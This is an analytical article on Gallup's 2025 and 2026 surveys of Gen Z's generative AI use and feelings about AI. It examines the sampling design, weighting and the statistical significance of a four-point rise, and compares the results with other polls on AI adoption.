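# Generative AI use among Gen Z in the 2026 Gallup survey: steady use and worsening feelings

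## The two Gallup surveys and how they were carried out

In April 2026, the polling company Gallup, the Walton Family Foundation and the investment firm GSV Ventures published a survey of how young Americans use generative AI and how they feel about it. According to Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026), 51% of people aged 14 to 29 use generative AI daily or weekly, compared with 47% in a similar survey a year earlier. The difference is small enough that it could be due to sampling chance. Over the same year, excitement and hope about AI fell and anger rose.

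The respondents belong to Generation Z (Gen Z), people born from 1997 to 2012. Because both surveys covered the same birth years, respondents were 13 to 28 years old in 2025 and 14 to 29 in 2026. The surveys form a repeated cross-section, meaning that Gallup asked a separate sample the same question each time. They can therefore show how the group changed, but not which individuals changed.

For the 2026 survey, Gallup's *Gen Z's AI Adoption Steady, but Skepticism Climbs* (2026) defines generative AI as technology that can create new content from a user's instructions, for example by writing, brainstorming or making images. ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini are familiar examples. This definition excludes much of what engineers call AI, including the systems that rank search results or recommend videos.

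### The partners

Gallup conducted both AI surveys, which appeared in Voices of Gen Z, its series with the Walton Family Foundation. The foundation, led by descendants of Walmart founder Sam Walton and his wife Helen, works on education, on rivers and oceans, and on the family's home region in Arkansas. Gallup announced a joint Gen Z research panel with the foundation in September 2023 (Gallup, 2023).

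GSV Ventures has a more direct stake in the subject, because it invests in education technology. The firm's own web page, *GSV Impact*, reports 82 companies in its portfolio and lists among its investment themes "Robo-Ed", the use of AI to widen access to education and speed up learning and teaching. Built In's company profile, *GSV Ventures*, names Coursera, ClassDojo and Course Hero among the firm's holdings. GSV therefore stands to gain if schools and students take up AI. The headline numbers show little sign of that interest, since an investor in AI for schools would not wish to report falling enthusiasm. The interest is more relevant to the accompanying advice, which readers can judge separately from the figures. Commenting on the 2025 results in Gallup's *Gen Z Is Using AI* (2025), GSV partner Jason Horne called for "real training, clear policies", and the 2026 report urges employers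 and educators to organise "structured, purposeful AI engagement".

The partners also described the same result differently. Gallup's article calls AI use "steady". The Walton Family Foundation's press release, *Gen Z Resentment Toward AI Grows as Adoption Stagnates* (2026), refers to growth that "has slowed to a crawl", which presents the four-point rise as real but disappointing.

### The Gallup Panel and the route to teenagers

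Both samples came from the Gallup Panel, a standing group of roughly 100,000 adults who answer surveys from time to time. Nobody can volunteer for the panel. Gallup says it contacts households at random, either by dialling random telephone numbers or by writing to randomly drawn home addresses (address-based sampling). People invited by letter need the single-use code in it to sign up. Recruiting by random invitation is the panel's main advantage over a survey that anyone can join through a website, which may attract large numbers of the people most interested in the topic or the reward.

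Gallup invites people to its panel at random, but who accepts is not random. Gallup (2022) put the typical recruitment rate at about 10%, and the typical response rate for a 15-minute survey open for a week at about 40%. At those rates, only about 4 in every 100 people Gallup approaches answer a given questionnaire, before accounting for those who leave the panel in between. These figures describe the panel in general, not the AI surveys. The share may well be lower for young people, because members under 30 leave at higher rates than others, as do Black and Hispanic members and people with a high school education or less. Gallup pays an average of about $5 a survey and can offer more to groups that tend not to respond.

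Both AI surveys ran on the web, so they missed panel members who take part only by post or telephone. This could matter for a survey about technology, though very few Americans in this age range are offline.

Gallup has not kept children on the panel since about 2012, so in 2026 it reached 695 respondents aged 14 to 18 through adult panel members who had reported a child of 18 or under in their household. The other 877 respondents, aged 18 to 29, were panel members themselves. Gallup's *How American Youth View and Use Artificial Intelligence* describes the same method for the 2025 survey, which had more than twice as many respondents.

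| | 2025 survey | 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Fieldwork | March 6–13, 2025 | February 24–March 4, 2026 |
| Ages | 13 to 28 | 14 to 29 |
| Respondents | 3,465 | 1,572 |
| Reached through a parent | 1,460 | 695 |
| Panel members | 2,005 | 877 |
| K-12 students | 1,460 | 656 |
| Gen Z adults | 2,005 | 916 |
| Margin of error, all respondents | ±2.4 points | ±3.6 points |
| Margin of error, K-12 students | ±3.3 points | ±5.4 points |
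| Margin of error, Gen Z adults | ±3.3 points | ±4.6 points |

"K-12 students" here are respondents still in school before college, and "Gen Z adults" are all other respondents, including college students. In 2025, the number of K-12 students equals the number of respondents Gallup reached through a parent. In 2026, Gallup reached 695 respondents through a parent, but at least 39 of them had already left school and so count as adults.

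After the interviews, Gallup weights the answers so that some people count more than others. Each person starts with a base weight that reflects their chance of selection. Gallup then usually applies a procedure called raking, which adjusts the weights to match the population on one characteristic, then on the next, and repeats the cycle until the sample matches on all of them at once. The AI reports do not list the characteristics, but Gallup (2026) lists them for another Voices of Gen Z survey, which it ran in May and June with the same design. They are gender, age, race, Hispanic ethnicity, education and region, with targets from the Census Bureau's American Community Survey.

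The 2026 sample shows why weighting is necessary. Ages 14 to 18 cover five of the sixteen years in the range, or around 31% of the population if every year is about the same size, but respondents recruited through their parents make up 44% of the interviews. Gallup therefore has to count each of them as about 0.7 of an interview on average to match the population by age. Weighting cannot correct for differences that the census does not record. If young people who are comfortable with online questionnaires also use AI more than others of the same age, sex and education, the estimate will still be too high after weighting.

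### What Gallup asked

The headline figure rests on one question, with the same wording in both years: "In your daily life, how often, if at all, do you use artificial intelligence?" Respondents chose from five answers:

- daily
- weekly
- monthly
- once every few months
- never

Gallup adds the first two together to get the share with at least weekly use, which in 2026 meant 22% daily and 29% weekly.

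The scale is coarse, so a person could use AI far more than a year ago and still give the same answer. A student who opens a chatbot every Sunday and one who does so five days a week may both answer "weekly", and "daily" covers a single query as well as six hours of work with a coding assistant. Gallup's printed question also uses the broad term "artificial intelligence" instead of "generative AI", so respondents would need to have the study's definition in mind to answer about generative AI alone.

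To measure feelings about AI, Gallup asked people how much they agreed with statements that begin "Artificial intelligence makes me ..." and end with an emotion. The 2025 survey covered four emotions (anxious, excited, hopeful and angry). Gallup added curiosity in 2026, so it has no trend yet. The answers run from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" with a neutral option in the middle, and the published percentages combine "strongly agree" and "agree". The excited share can therefore fall because people move from "agree" to "neither agree nor disagree", even if they haven't turned against AI. Because each emotion is a separate item, the same person can also report being both excited and anxious. In 2025, 17% of respondents reported at least one positive and one negative emotion.

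### Margin of error and design effect

A survey of 1,572 people can only estimate the figure for tens of millions. The margin of error expresses how far off that estimate may be because of chance in who was sampled. Public Wise's *Research 101*, quoting Pew Research Center, explains that at the 95% level, a pollster who ran the same survey 100 times would expect about 95 of the results to fall within the margin of the true value. Gallup's margin for the whole 2026 sample is 3.6 points, so the range around the 51% is roughly 47% to 55%.

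For a simple random sample, in which every person has the same chance of selection and the same weight, the margin is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share giving an answer and n the number of people. With p at one half, where the margin is widest, and n at 1,572, the result is 2.5 points. Gallup's published margin is nearly half as large again.

The gap comes from the design effect, which Langer Research defines as a measure of how much sampling variability differs from that of a simple random sample, for instance because of weighting. Its size is the square of the ratio of the two margins, (3.6/2.5)², or about 2.1 before rounding. Dividing 1,572 by this figure gives an effective sample of about 740, so the weighted survey is about as precise as a simple random sample of 740 interviews.

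Weighting makes a survey less precise because the result depends more on some people's answers than on others'. If 50 people count for half an interview each and another 50 count for one and a half, the weights still add up to 100, but an unusual answer in the second group shifts the result three times as much as one in the first. By the standard approximation (the square of the summed weights, divided by the sum of the squared weights), those 100 interviews are only as precise as 80 equally weighted ones. Gallup's weights must vary a good deal more than the weights in this example.

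The same calculation gives a design effect of about 2.1 for 2025 as well, and an effective sample of about 1,670. The 2026 survey is therefore less precise only because it is smaller. Its effective samples are about 330 for the 656 K-12 students and about 450 for the 916 Gen Z adults. Gallup gives no margins of error for daily users or for people who never use AI, but notes that margins are larger for smaller groups.

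### What self-reports can miss

These margins of error cover only chance in who answered. They don't account for people misreporting their AI use, which can happen in several ways.

People often do not recognise AI when they use it. In late 2024 Gallup (2025) asked 3,975 adults on the same panel about AI-enabled products. While 36% thought they had used one in the past week, 99% had used at least one of six common ones. This gap exaggerates the problem for the Gen Z surveys, because the six include products such as navigation apps and virtual assistants, many of which are not generative AI. The harder cases are AI-written search summaries and drafting buttons in email programs, which do create new content, although the user may never have asked for it. Wording alone can also change results substantially. Brookings' *How are Americans using AI* cites a Pew survey in which 57% of adults reported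 interacting with AI at least several times a week, while only 33% had ever used a chatbot.

"Daily life" is another loose term. Respondents might take it to cover everything they do, or might leave out homework and paid work, where much AI use happens. Gallup asked about work separately in 2025, and 30% of Gen Z adults used AI for their work at least monthly, compared with 59% in daily life. Those numbers fit either reading. No one seems to have tested directly how young people understand the phrase, but older research suggests that unclear terms make answers less stable. Brener, Billy and Grady (2003), in *Assessment of Factors Affecting the Validity of Self-Reported Health-Risk Behavior Among Adolescents*, describe a study in which people who had reported using a drug were more likely to later deny using tranquilizers and barbiturates than marijuana and cocaine, probably because they were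 less sure what tranquilizers and barbiturates were.

Embarrassment may also lead students to underreport their AI use. *Underreporting of AI use*, by Yier Ling, Alex Kale and Alex Imas, surveyed 338 university students about their own AI use and that of their peers. About 60% reported using AI themselves, but the students estimated that around 90% of their peers did, according to the University of Chicago's *Are students hiding their AI use?* In a second survey, students mostly attributed the gap to shame and fear of looking incompetent. That explanation is plausible, but students may also overestimate their peers' use, as KQED points out, so the 30-point gap is not a measure of concealment.

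In *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, Nguyen and Goto (2024) used a list experiment to study cheating with AI among Vietnamese undergraduates. In a list experiment, each person reports only how many statements on a list are true of them, and one group's list contains an extra, sensitive statement. The difference between the groups' averages gives an estimate of how common the sensitive behaviour is without revealing who does it. The estimated rate of cheating was almost three times as high as the rate found by asking directly. Gallup asked only about AI use in general, which is much less shameful than cheating.

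Gallup contacted the teenagers in its samples through a parent, and a parent may have been in the room while they answered. Research on other behaviour suggests that this could affect their answers. Brener and colleagues found that adolescents report more alcohol and drug use in school surveys than in household surveys, presumably because home offers less privacy. For *The Association of Survey Setting and Mode with Self-Reported Health Risk Behaviors*, researchers randomly assigned 4,506 high school students to answer identical questions at home or at school, and the setting made a significant difference for 30 of 55 behaviours. Using paper or a computer made a significant difference for only 7. The effect on Gallup's question is probably smaller, because AI use carries much lighter penalties than drug use, but a teenager whose school or parents restrict AI has a motive to underreport it.

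Most of these errors lower the estimate of use. If they were equally strong in both years, they would largely cancel out in the comparison between 2025 and 2026, and asking the identical question both times helps with that comparison. But their strength may have changed. Among students whose school has an AI policy, the share allowed to use AI for schoolwork rose from 55% to 65% between the surveys, which may have made some of them more willing to admit using it. Growing hostility to AI among people their age could have made others more reluctant.

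## How much use changed between 2025 and 2026

Answers to Gallup's question about how often people use AI were close in every category in 2025 and 2026.

| Answer | 2025 | 2026 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 19% | 22% | +3 |
| Weekly | 28% | 29% | +1 |
| Monthly or once every few months | 32% | 31% | −1 |
| Never | 21% | 19% | −2 |

The 2026 column adds up to 101% because of rounding. Gallup splits the third row of that column into 11% who use AI monthly and 20% who use it once every few months. The last two rows for 2025 follow from Gallup's statement that 79% of Gen Z ever use AI. *No, everyone is not using AI for everything* (Weinberg, 2026) lists the same totals.

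Three of the four percentage points of growth in at least weekly use came from daily users. These are net changes, so a four-point rise could mean that 4% of Gen Z took up regular use and nobody stopped, or that 14% took it up while 10% gave it up. A repeated cross-section can't show which happened.

### Testing the four-point rise

The margin of error was 2.4 points in 2025 and 3.6 points in 2026. The change between the two years is less certain than either percentage alone, because chance may have pushed one estimate down and the other up. Pew Research Center also warns readers of election polls that the margin for a change between two polls "may be larger than you think".

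For two independent samples, the combined margin is the square root of the sum of the squared margins:

√(2.4² + 3.6²) = √18.7 ≈ 4.3 points

The estimated change is 4 points, plus or minus 4.3, so the surveys are compatible with anything from essentially no change (a fall of 0.3 points) to growth of about 8 points. Gallup's published margins already include the design effect of weighting, so it doesn't need to be added again. Langer Research Associates' *MoE Machine*, an online calculator for such comparisons, lets users add it for polls whose margins leave it out.

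Another way to test the change is to calculate how often chance alone would produce it. Dividing 4.3 by 1.96 gives a standard error of 2.2 points for the change, so the observed rise is about 1.8 standard errors from zero. If use had not changed, two surveys of this precision would still differ by four points or more, in either direction, about 7% of the time. Pollsters conventionally treat a change as statistically significant when that figure is below 5%.

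The result is close enough that rounding could change it. The unrounded figures behind 47% and 51% could be 3 to 5 points apart, and a 5-point gap would pass the test. Gallup has the unrounded data and describes the two years as "statistically similar", so the gap presumably does not pass. The formula also assumes that the samples are independent, but both came from the same standing panel. Some people may have answered in both years, which would make the comparison slightly more precise than calculated.

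The second survey's smaller sample made a bigger difference to the finding that use did not change. If that survey had been as precise as the first, the combined margin of error would have been 3.4 points, and the same four-point rise would have been statistically significant.

The changes in daily users and non-users are also within the margin of error. Gallup recorded a 3-point rise in the share of daily users and a 2-point fall in the share of non-users. The margins for these changes are about 3.5 and 3.4 points, using the effective sample sizes of about 1,670 and 740 estimated earlier. The two changes add little to the evidence of growth from the headline figure because they come from the same respondents.

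### No detectable growth is not the same as no growth

A test can only find changes that are large enough for the sample. Here, the observed rise had to exceed 4.3 points to count as detectable. If use had truly risen by 4 points, repeated pairs of surveys would give results scattered around 4, and slightly more than half of them would fall short of the threshold. The chance of detecting a real change is called the statistical power of the test, and it depends on the size of the change:

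| True rise in at least weekly use | Chance that surveys of this precision would detect it |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 15% |
| 4 points | 44% |
| 6 points | 78% |
| 8 points | 95% |

Researchers often aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real change. These surveys reach that only for a rise of a little over 6 points, so they would often have missed a smaller one. Yet even a 4-point rise in one year would be meaningful growth for a technology that half the group already uses every week.

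The surveys therefore show no detectable growth in use, which is a weaker finding than no growth. Gizmodo's *Gen Z's Use of AI Is Plateauing as Youth Feel Less Hopeful* makes the stronger claim, saying there is "also no increase" since 2025. Gallup's own report does the same with the heading "While AI adoption has not increased, negative sentiment has". The best estimate from the two surveys is a rise of 4 points, and a true rise of 8 points would fit the data as well as no change would.

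To show that use had levelled off, Gallup would need to rule out any growth large enough to matter. If the smallest rise that matters is 2 points, the combined margin of error would have to be no more than 2 points, even if both surveys had found the same percentage. With weights like Gallup's, that would take about 10,000 interviews in each year, but the surveys had 3,465 and 1,572.

The surveys were large enough to easily detect the 14-point fall in excitement about AI. But if use changed at all, it changed too little for a sample of this size to confirm.

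### Whether growth slowed

The Walton Family Foundation claimed in its press release that growth "has slowed to a crawl." Showing a slowdown requires growth rates for two periods, but the 2025 and 2026 surveys give only one, a rise of 4 points in a year. Without a figure from 2024 or earlier, Gallup's data can't show how that compares with earlier growth.

Gallup does not appear to have asked Gen Z a comparable question before 2025. Gallup's research page for the foundation lists joint publications from 2023 onward, but the first with AI in the title date from 2025. The earlier ones cover subjects such as parenting, water and students' views of their schools. Gallup may have asked about AI in an older survey without reporting the results, but neither AI report includes an earlier figure for use.

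A different company, Impact Research, ran earlier polls of students for the foundation. In the first, early in 2023, 22% of students used ChatGPT at least weekly, according to the Walton Family Foundation (2023). In a poll that summer, a quarter of students aged 12 to 18 did, according to Education Week (2023). By May 2024, 49% of students of that age used ChatGPT at least weekly for school, according to FutureEd.

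The Impact Research polls suggest that use among students grew quickly between 2023 and 2024. Gallup's 47% and 51% can't show whether that growth then levelled off, because Gallup surveyed a different population and asked a different question. Impact Research asked school students about ChatGPT, and in 2024 specifically about schoolwork, while Gallup asked people up to the age of 28 about any AI in their daily life.

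There is a better argument for a slowdown that isn't in the press release. Few people used generative AI regularly before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Reaching 47% by March 2025 required average growth of about 20 points a year, far above even the 8-point upper end for the following year. So growth among Gen Z has very probably slowed at some point since 2022, but this doesn't show when. Use could have risen quickly in 2023 and 2024 and already been growing by only 4 points a year when Gallup first asked, in which case growth didn't slow between the two surveys.

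A single earlier Gallup survey might not have shown whether growth slowed, either. If Gallup had run one in 2024 with the same precision as in 2025, the 2025 figure would be used twice, as the end of one year's growth and the start of the next, and the margin of error for the difference between the two growth rates would be about 6.5 points. Use would have had to rise by more than 10 points from 2024 to 2025 for a 4-point rise the next year to count as a detectable slowdown.

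Gallup ran a larger Gen Z survey of 3,199 people in May and June 2026, but its press release contains no figure for AI use. A third result on the same question would be the most useful new evidence.

### A generation that is one year older

The surveys covered the same birth years, so the group was a year older in 2026. Some of the change could come from events such as starting high school, leaving it or finding a first job, even if AI played the same role at each stage of life in both years.

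Students entering and leaving high school probably had little effect on the overall rate. In 2025, Gallup found that 41% of middle school students, 53% of high school students and 45% of Gen Z adults used generative AI at least weekly. Gen Z spans sixteen birth years, so about a sixteenth of it enters high school each year and another sixteenth leaves. If both groups had taken on the 2025 rate of their new stage, the new high school students would have raised the overall rate by about 0.8 points and the school leavers would have lowered it by 0.5, a net increase of around a quarter of a point. This estimate leaves out other effects of age, such as moving from college to work.

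The plateau applies to a fixed birth cohort, so it may not hold for young people in general. A survey of everyone aged 14 to 29 would lose its oldest members each year and gain new 14-year-olds, whereas Gallup's Gen Z surveys exclude anyone born after 2012. If each new group of teenagers uses AI more than the previous one did at the same age, use among young people will keep rising even after Gen Z's has levelled off. The two groups will also differ more over time. In 2030, Gen Z will be aged 18 to 33, and hardly any of them will still be at school.

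### What the frequency scale leaves out

Because the answer categories are so coarse, even a proven plateau would show only that the share of people who use AI regularly had stopped growing. Those people could still be using it for longer sessions, new purposes or heavier tasks. A student who asked a chatbot to define a word once a week in 2025 and had an AI agent build a working website once a week in 2026 would answer "weekly" both times.

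In the 2026 survey, Gen Z often turned to AI first when looking for information, and at least four in ten used it for writing, brainstorming and making decisions, according to the Walton Family Foundation's *Guiding Gen Z Through The Age of AI* (2026). The report gives no 2025 figures for these tasks, so we can't tell whether Gen Z was using AI for more things than a year earlier.

Gallup overlooks this difference and so makes a doubtful comparison. It contrasts Gen Z's "leveling off" with the wider market, where the share of work hours spent using generative AI rose from 4.1% to 5.7%, according to Bick, Blandin and Deming's research for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. Gallup suggests from this that meaningful adoption among young people "is not growing on its own". But the share of hours can rise this much without anyone new using AI, if existing users spend more time on it. Gallup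 did not ask Gen Z about hours, so theirs may have risen just as fast.

The headline figure of 51% combines weekly and daily users, so it also doesn't show how many people moved from one group to the other. Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* (2026) reports that the share of all US adults using AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August, using polls by the research group Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos. Those polls cover a wider age range and use a different question, but they show how quickly frequency can change. Gallup's interviews ended on March 4, before most of that rise.

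### Use by race and gender

Gallup also published rates of weekly or more frequent use for several groups in both years. The last column below shows an estimated margin of error for each change, because Gallup doesn't report the number of respondents or the margin of error for these groups.

| Group | 2025 | 2026 | Change in points | Approximate margin for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 65% | 60% | −5 | ±17 |
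| Black | 52% | 57% | +5 | ±11 |
| Hispanic | 45% | 52% | +7 | ±9 |
| White | 42% | 47% | +5 | ±6 |
| Male | 51% | 54% | +3 | ±6 |
| Female | 44% | 50% | +6 | ±6 |

Each estimate is the 4.3-point margin for the whole sample divided by the square root of the group's share of respondents. A group that makes up a quarter of respondents therefore has a margin twice as wide as the whole sample's. The table assumes that half of respondents are men and half are women, and that half are White, a quarter Hispanic, a seventh Black and a sixteenth Asian. The true margins could differ by a point or more, especially if Gallup's weights vary more in some groups than in others.

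All six changes fall within these margins. The rise among women comes closest to exceeding its margin, at 6 points against 6.1, but this is weak evidence of a real change because checking several groups makes a chance finding more likely. With six independent tests and no real change in any group, the chance of at least one false positive is about one in four.

The rise in five of the six groups is no stronger evidence of growth than the total alone, because the table sorts the same people twice, by race and by gender. If the overall figure goes up for any reason, including chance, most of the groups will go up with it. Asian respondents are the smallest group in the table, and their 5-point fall is well within what chance could produce, so it doesn't show that they are turning away from AI.

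Differences between groups in the same year are somewhat more convincing than any of the one-year changes, because the groups ranked in the same order in both surveys. Asian respondents reported the most use, followed by Black, Hispanic and White respondents, and the gap between Black and White respondents was 10 points each time.

The gap between men and women is less clear. It was 7 points in 2025 and 4 points in 2026. If men and women each make up half the sample, the margin of error for the gap is twice that for the whole sample, or 4.8 points in 2025 and 7.2 in 2026. Only the 2025 gap was larger than its margin of error, although Gallup still reports higher use among male respondents in 2026. The surveys also don't show that women are catching up, because the gap shrank by 3 points and the margin of error for that change is almost 9.

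### How Gallup, the foundation and the press described the result

Gallup and the foundation have described the same two percentages in contradictory ways. Gallup describes use as "steady" and "essentially unchanged" in its article, and as "plateauing" in its full report. The foundation used "stagnates" in the headline of its press release, but on its web page for the survey that same day, it described use as "up four points from last year" and, a few lines later, as "steady usage".

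News outlets were split in a similar way. Semafor's *American Gen Zers are growing more uneasy about AI* (2026) opens by reporting that "slightly more" young people are using AI. The 74's *Gen Z increasingly skeptical of — and angry about — artificial intelligence* (2026) describes both "nearly the same rate" of use and "only a slight increase". Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026) describes use as "largely unchanged", and Gallup researcher Zach Hrynowski attributes the plateau to "reticent acceptance" that the technology is here to stay. Weinberg concludes that adoption has "all but stalled". By contrast, Stewart and Tanner write in the Brookings Institution's *Policy—not PR—will determine Gen Z’s trust in AI* (2026) that Gen Z's use "has risen".

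Semafor and The 74 match the data most closely, since both report a small rise in the estimate, but neither mentions that the rise could be due to chance. "Steady" is reasonable shorthand for a change that the survey could not detect, as long as readers don't take it as proof that use stayed the same. "Stagnates" and "stalled" are harder to defend because they imply that growth was under way and then stopped. They also suggest disappointment, which depends on how much growth someone expected. A year before its press release on stagnation, the foundation had announced Gallup's first AI survey by saying that Gen Z was "diving headfirst into the AI era". At least weekly use was then 47%, four points lower than in the 2026 survey.

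Gallup does not treat small changes consistently. It calls a four-point rise in use "essentially unchanged" but reports an increase in the share of K-12 students who expect to need AI skills for college or other classes after high school, which went from 47% to 52%. That five-point rise is further from statistical significance because students are a smaller group, with margins of error of 3.3 and 5.4 points in the two surveys and a combined margin of 6.3 points for the change.

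## What other surveys and usage records show about young people's use

Gallup's two surveys can't distinguish slow growth from no growth. Other pollsters surveyed young adults over the same months, and Pew Research Center has four years of figures compared with Gallup's two. Nearly all of these surveys exclude people under 18, so they can test the plateau only among Gen Z adults.

### ChatGPT use among adults under 30

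Pew surveyed 5,119 US adults from February 17 to 23, 2026, finishing the day before Gallup started. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report in *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* that 66% of adults under 30 use chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot, up from 55% in 2024. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) dates the earlier survey to summer 2024, so the 11-point rise took about a year and a half. Over the same period, use among people aged 30 to 49 rose 20 points, from 41% to 61%.

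Two readings can't show when growth slowed, but Pew has asked about ChatGPT every year since 2023. These are the shares of each age group who use it, from Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues' *Appendix* (2026):

| | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 33% | 21% | 13% | 4% |
| 2024 | 43% | 27% | 17% | 6% |
| 2025 | 58% | 41% | 25% | 10% |
| 2026 | 61% | 55% | 37% | 19% |
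| Change 2024–25, in points | +15 | +14 | +8 | +4 |
| Change 2025–26, in points | +3 | +14 | +12 | +9 |

Growth among adults under 30 fell from 15 points to 3, while growth in the two oldest groups sped up. Pew counts the latest change as a rise in every age group except the youngest. If people under 30 make up about a fifth of Pew's respondents, or roughly 1,000 a year, a one-year change would need to exceed 4.3 points to be statistically significant, even before accounting for weighting.

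We can also use this series to test for a slowdown. The two growth rates for adults under 30 differ by 12 points. With the same assumed sample size and weights as uneven as Gallup's, the margin of error for that difference would be about 11 points. The difference barely exceeds that margin, and it would not if Pew interviewed noticeably fewer young adults than assumed.

The result is less certain because Pew changed its question. Until 2025 it asked "Have you ever used ChatGPT?" and asked only people who had heard at least a little about ChatGPT. In 2026 it asked about several chatbots and reported the share who "ever use" each one. Someone who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 and gave up would have answered yes to the old question but might answer no to the new one. More young adults than older adults were in that position, because more of them had tried ChatGPT.

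If a tenth of the people who had used ChatGPT by 2025 had since stopped, the new wording would lower the 2026 figure by about 6 points for adults under 30, 4 points for those aged 30 to 49 and 1 point for the oldest group. Without the change in wording, use among adults under 30 would have grown by about 9 points. The slowdown would no longer be clear, although use would still have grown less in the youngest group than in any other.

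ChatGPT's figures could also miss young people who moved to a competitor. Even so, chatbot use among adults under 30 rose by at most 8 points from 2025 to 2026, apart from sampling error and the change in wording. In 2025, 58% had used ChatGPT, so at least that many had used some chatbot, and in 2026, 66% used one.

Pew's youngest group takes in new 18-year-olds each year, while Gallup follows the same generation as it ages. Pew's series also shows only a small rise, which suggests that the plateau, at least among adults, is not just a result of Gallup's approach.

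People aged 30 to 49 have caught up with adults under 30 in chatbot use. They are 5 points behind, which Pew calls "on par", and 34% of them use chatbots daily, compared with 31% of the younger group. Use at work is also nearly equal, at 43% and 41% of those with jobs. If next year's figures show growth in the older group's use also slowing once it reaches around 60%, the slowdown may have more to do with how many people already use ChatGPT than with anything particular to Gen Z.

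### A survey that found fast growth in 2025

The research organisation NORC found something quite different in its *AI Adoption Report* (2026), which draws on three surveys, each of 1,090 to 1,245 US adults, carried out between Gallup's two Gen Z surveys. NORC asked how often people used AI "for personal activities in your everyday life" and offered four answers: daily, weekly, occasionally and never.

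| Used AI for personal activities at least occasionally | April 2025 | August 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 18–29 | 54% | 70% | 73% |
| Ages 30–44 | 61% | 70% | 65% |
| Ages 45–59 | 50% | 59% | 66% |
| Ages 60 and over | 36% | 44% | 50% |

Use among the youngest adults rose by 19 points in seven months, more than in any other group. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole rise. If a fifth of the respondents were under 30, the margin of error for the change would be about 12 points with weights like Gallup's. The rise from August to November was only 3 points, well within the margin of error, so the surveys are also consistent with a rapid increase over the summer followed by a plateau.

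These figures are hard to reconcile with Gallup's. In March 2025, 79% of Gen Z told Gallup that they used AI at least occasionally, but a month later only 54% of young adults in NORC's survey said they used it. By the following winter the gap had shrunk to 8 points, with Gallup at 81% and NORC at 73%. If students and workers first used AI for school or work, NORC's phrase "personal activities" may have led them to leave out those uses. NORC's figure would then have risen toward Gallup's as they started using AI for other things. This would explain both the initial gap and the growth in NORC's figure, but neither pollster has tested it.

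The conflict is over how many people use AI at all. NORC's age figures combine daily, weekly and occasional users, so they don't directly contradict Gallup's result for at least weekly use. Many of the new users may have used AI only occasionally.

### The rise in spring 2026

More recent surveys of all adults show a large increase in AI use after Gallup finished its interviews. In *Human Purpose in Peril*, Rainie and Anderson (2026) report on a survey of 1,505 US adults that Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center conducted from May 14 to 18, 2026. They found that 65% had used a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, in the past week, which they describe as an increase from 52% in early 2025.

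The two percentages probably measure different things. The polling company SSRS carried out the earlier survey, and its *Close encounters of the AI kind* reports that half of adults said they "have used" these models. If 52% is the share who had ever used one, the share who had used one in the past week must have been lower, and weekly use grew by more than 13 points.

A tracking survey by Edison Research at SSRS allows a cleaner comparison because both waves measured past-week use. According to PPC Land's *65% of Americans now use AI weekly* (2026), the share of adults who had used at least one AI platform in the past week rose from 52% on February 5–9, 2026, to 65% on May 14–18. SSRS's *Weekly AI usage up 36 million Americans in three months* (2026) calls the growth "monumental". Each wave had about 1,000 respondents, and the margin of error for the change is about 5 points.

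The tracker and the Elon survey should count as one piece of evidence. They have the same dates and the same figures for any use (65%), ChatGPT (43%), Gemini (38%) and Claude (9%), so they probably share respondents.

Part of the tracker's increase may come from SSRS adding Meta AI to its list of products on March 10, between the two waves. In May, 14% of adults reported using Meta AI, but most of them probably used another chatbot too and would have counted as users anyway. In the Elon survey, about 24% of adults used only one product. If Meta AI's share of those people matches its share of all the products respondents named, the addition accounts for about 2 points of the 13-point increase.

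The tracker's figures for May also show that use is highest among younger adults:

- 78% of people aged 18 to 34
- 70% of people aged 35 to 54
- 51% of people aged 55 and over

Young adults probably contributed to the increase, though the published results have no matching age figures for February. People under 35 are roughly 30% of adults. If their use had already been at 78% in February, use among everyone else would have had to rise from about 41% to 59% in three months. Rainie and Anderson also write that growth since early 2025 "spans all demographic groups", although the groups they single out are people of color, parents of minor children and workers.

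Near-daily use also rose sharply after March in the Epoch AI and Ipsos polls. Even if Gen Z's use was flat in the year to March 2026, it may have risen since.

The Elon survey also found that 36% of users aged 18 to 29 had built their own custom AI agent, compared with 20% of all users.

### Evidence from other countries

The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism has asked about generative AI in the same six countries for three years. Its *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) shows that weekly use rose from 18% in 2024 to 34% in 2025. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that weekly use reached 51% in 2026, or 49% in the United States. These figures cover adults of all ages. Use grew about as much from 2025 to 2026 as it had the year before.

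*Generative AI and News Report 2026* (Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher, 2026) also reports that daily use rose from 16% to 28% between the last two surveys. The polling company YouGov surveyed about 2,000 people online in each country from August 14 to September 28, 2026. It filled quotas for characteristics such as age and education instead of recruiting at random, so the researchers treat differences of up to 2 points as meaningless.

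Use still skews younger in this survey, but young people alone can't account for the 17-point rise in weekly use among all adults. If a fifth of adults are under 30 and half of them already used AI weekly in 2025, the other half would have added only 10 points even if they had all started.

The institute's separate *Digital News Report* allows a comparison by age, but only for the use of chatbots to get news. The Star's *Poll finds public turning to AI bots for news updates* (2025) reports that 7% of 97,000 people in 48 countries used them this way, including 15% of those under 25. A year later, the shares were 10% overall and 17% among people aged 18 to 24, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low*. The share rose 2 points in the youngest group and 4 points among those aged 25 to 34.

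That resembles Pew's ChatGPT figures, in which the youngest adults still have the highest use, but their use is growing more slowly than that of people slightly older. It is weak evidence of a plateau in the United States, because most of the growth in news use came from Asia, Africa, Latin America and Southern and Eastern Europe.

### Why hours and access at work are different measures

Bick, Blandin and Deming found that the share of work hours spent using AI rose from 4.1% to 5.7%. Gallup contrasts Gen Z's steady use with a 50% rise in workers' access to AI. Neither measure is comparable with the share of young people who use AI each week.

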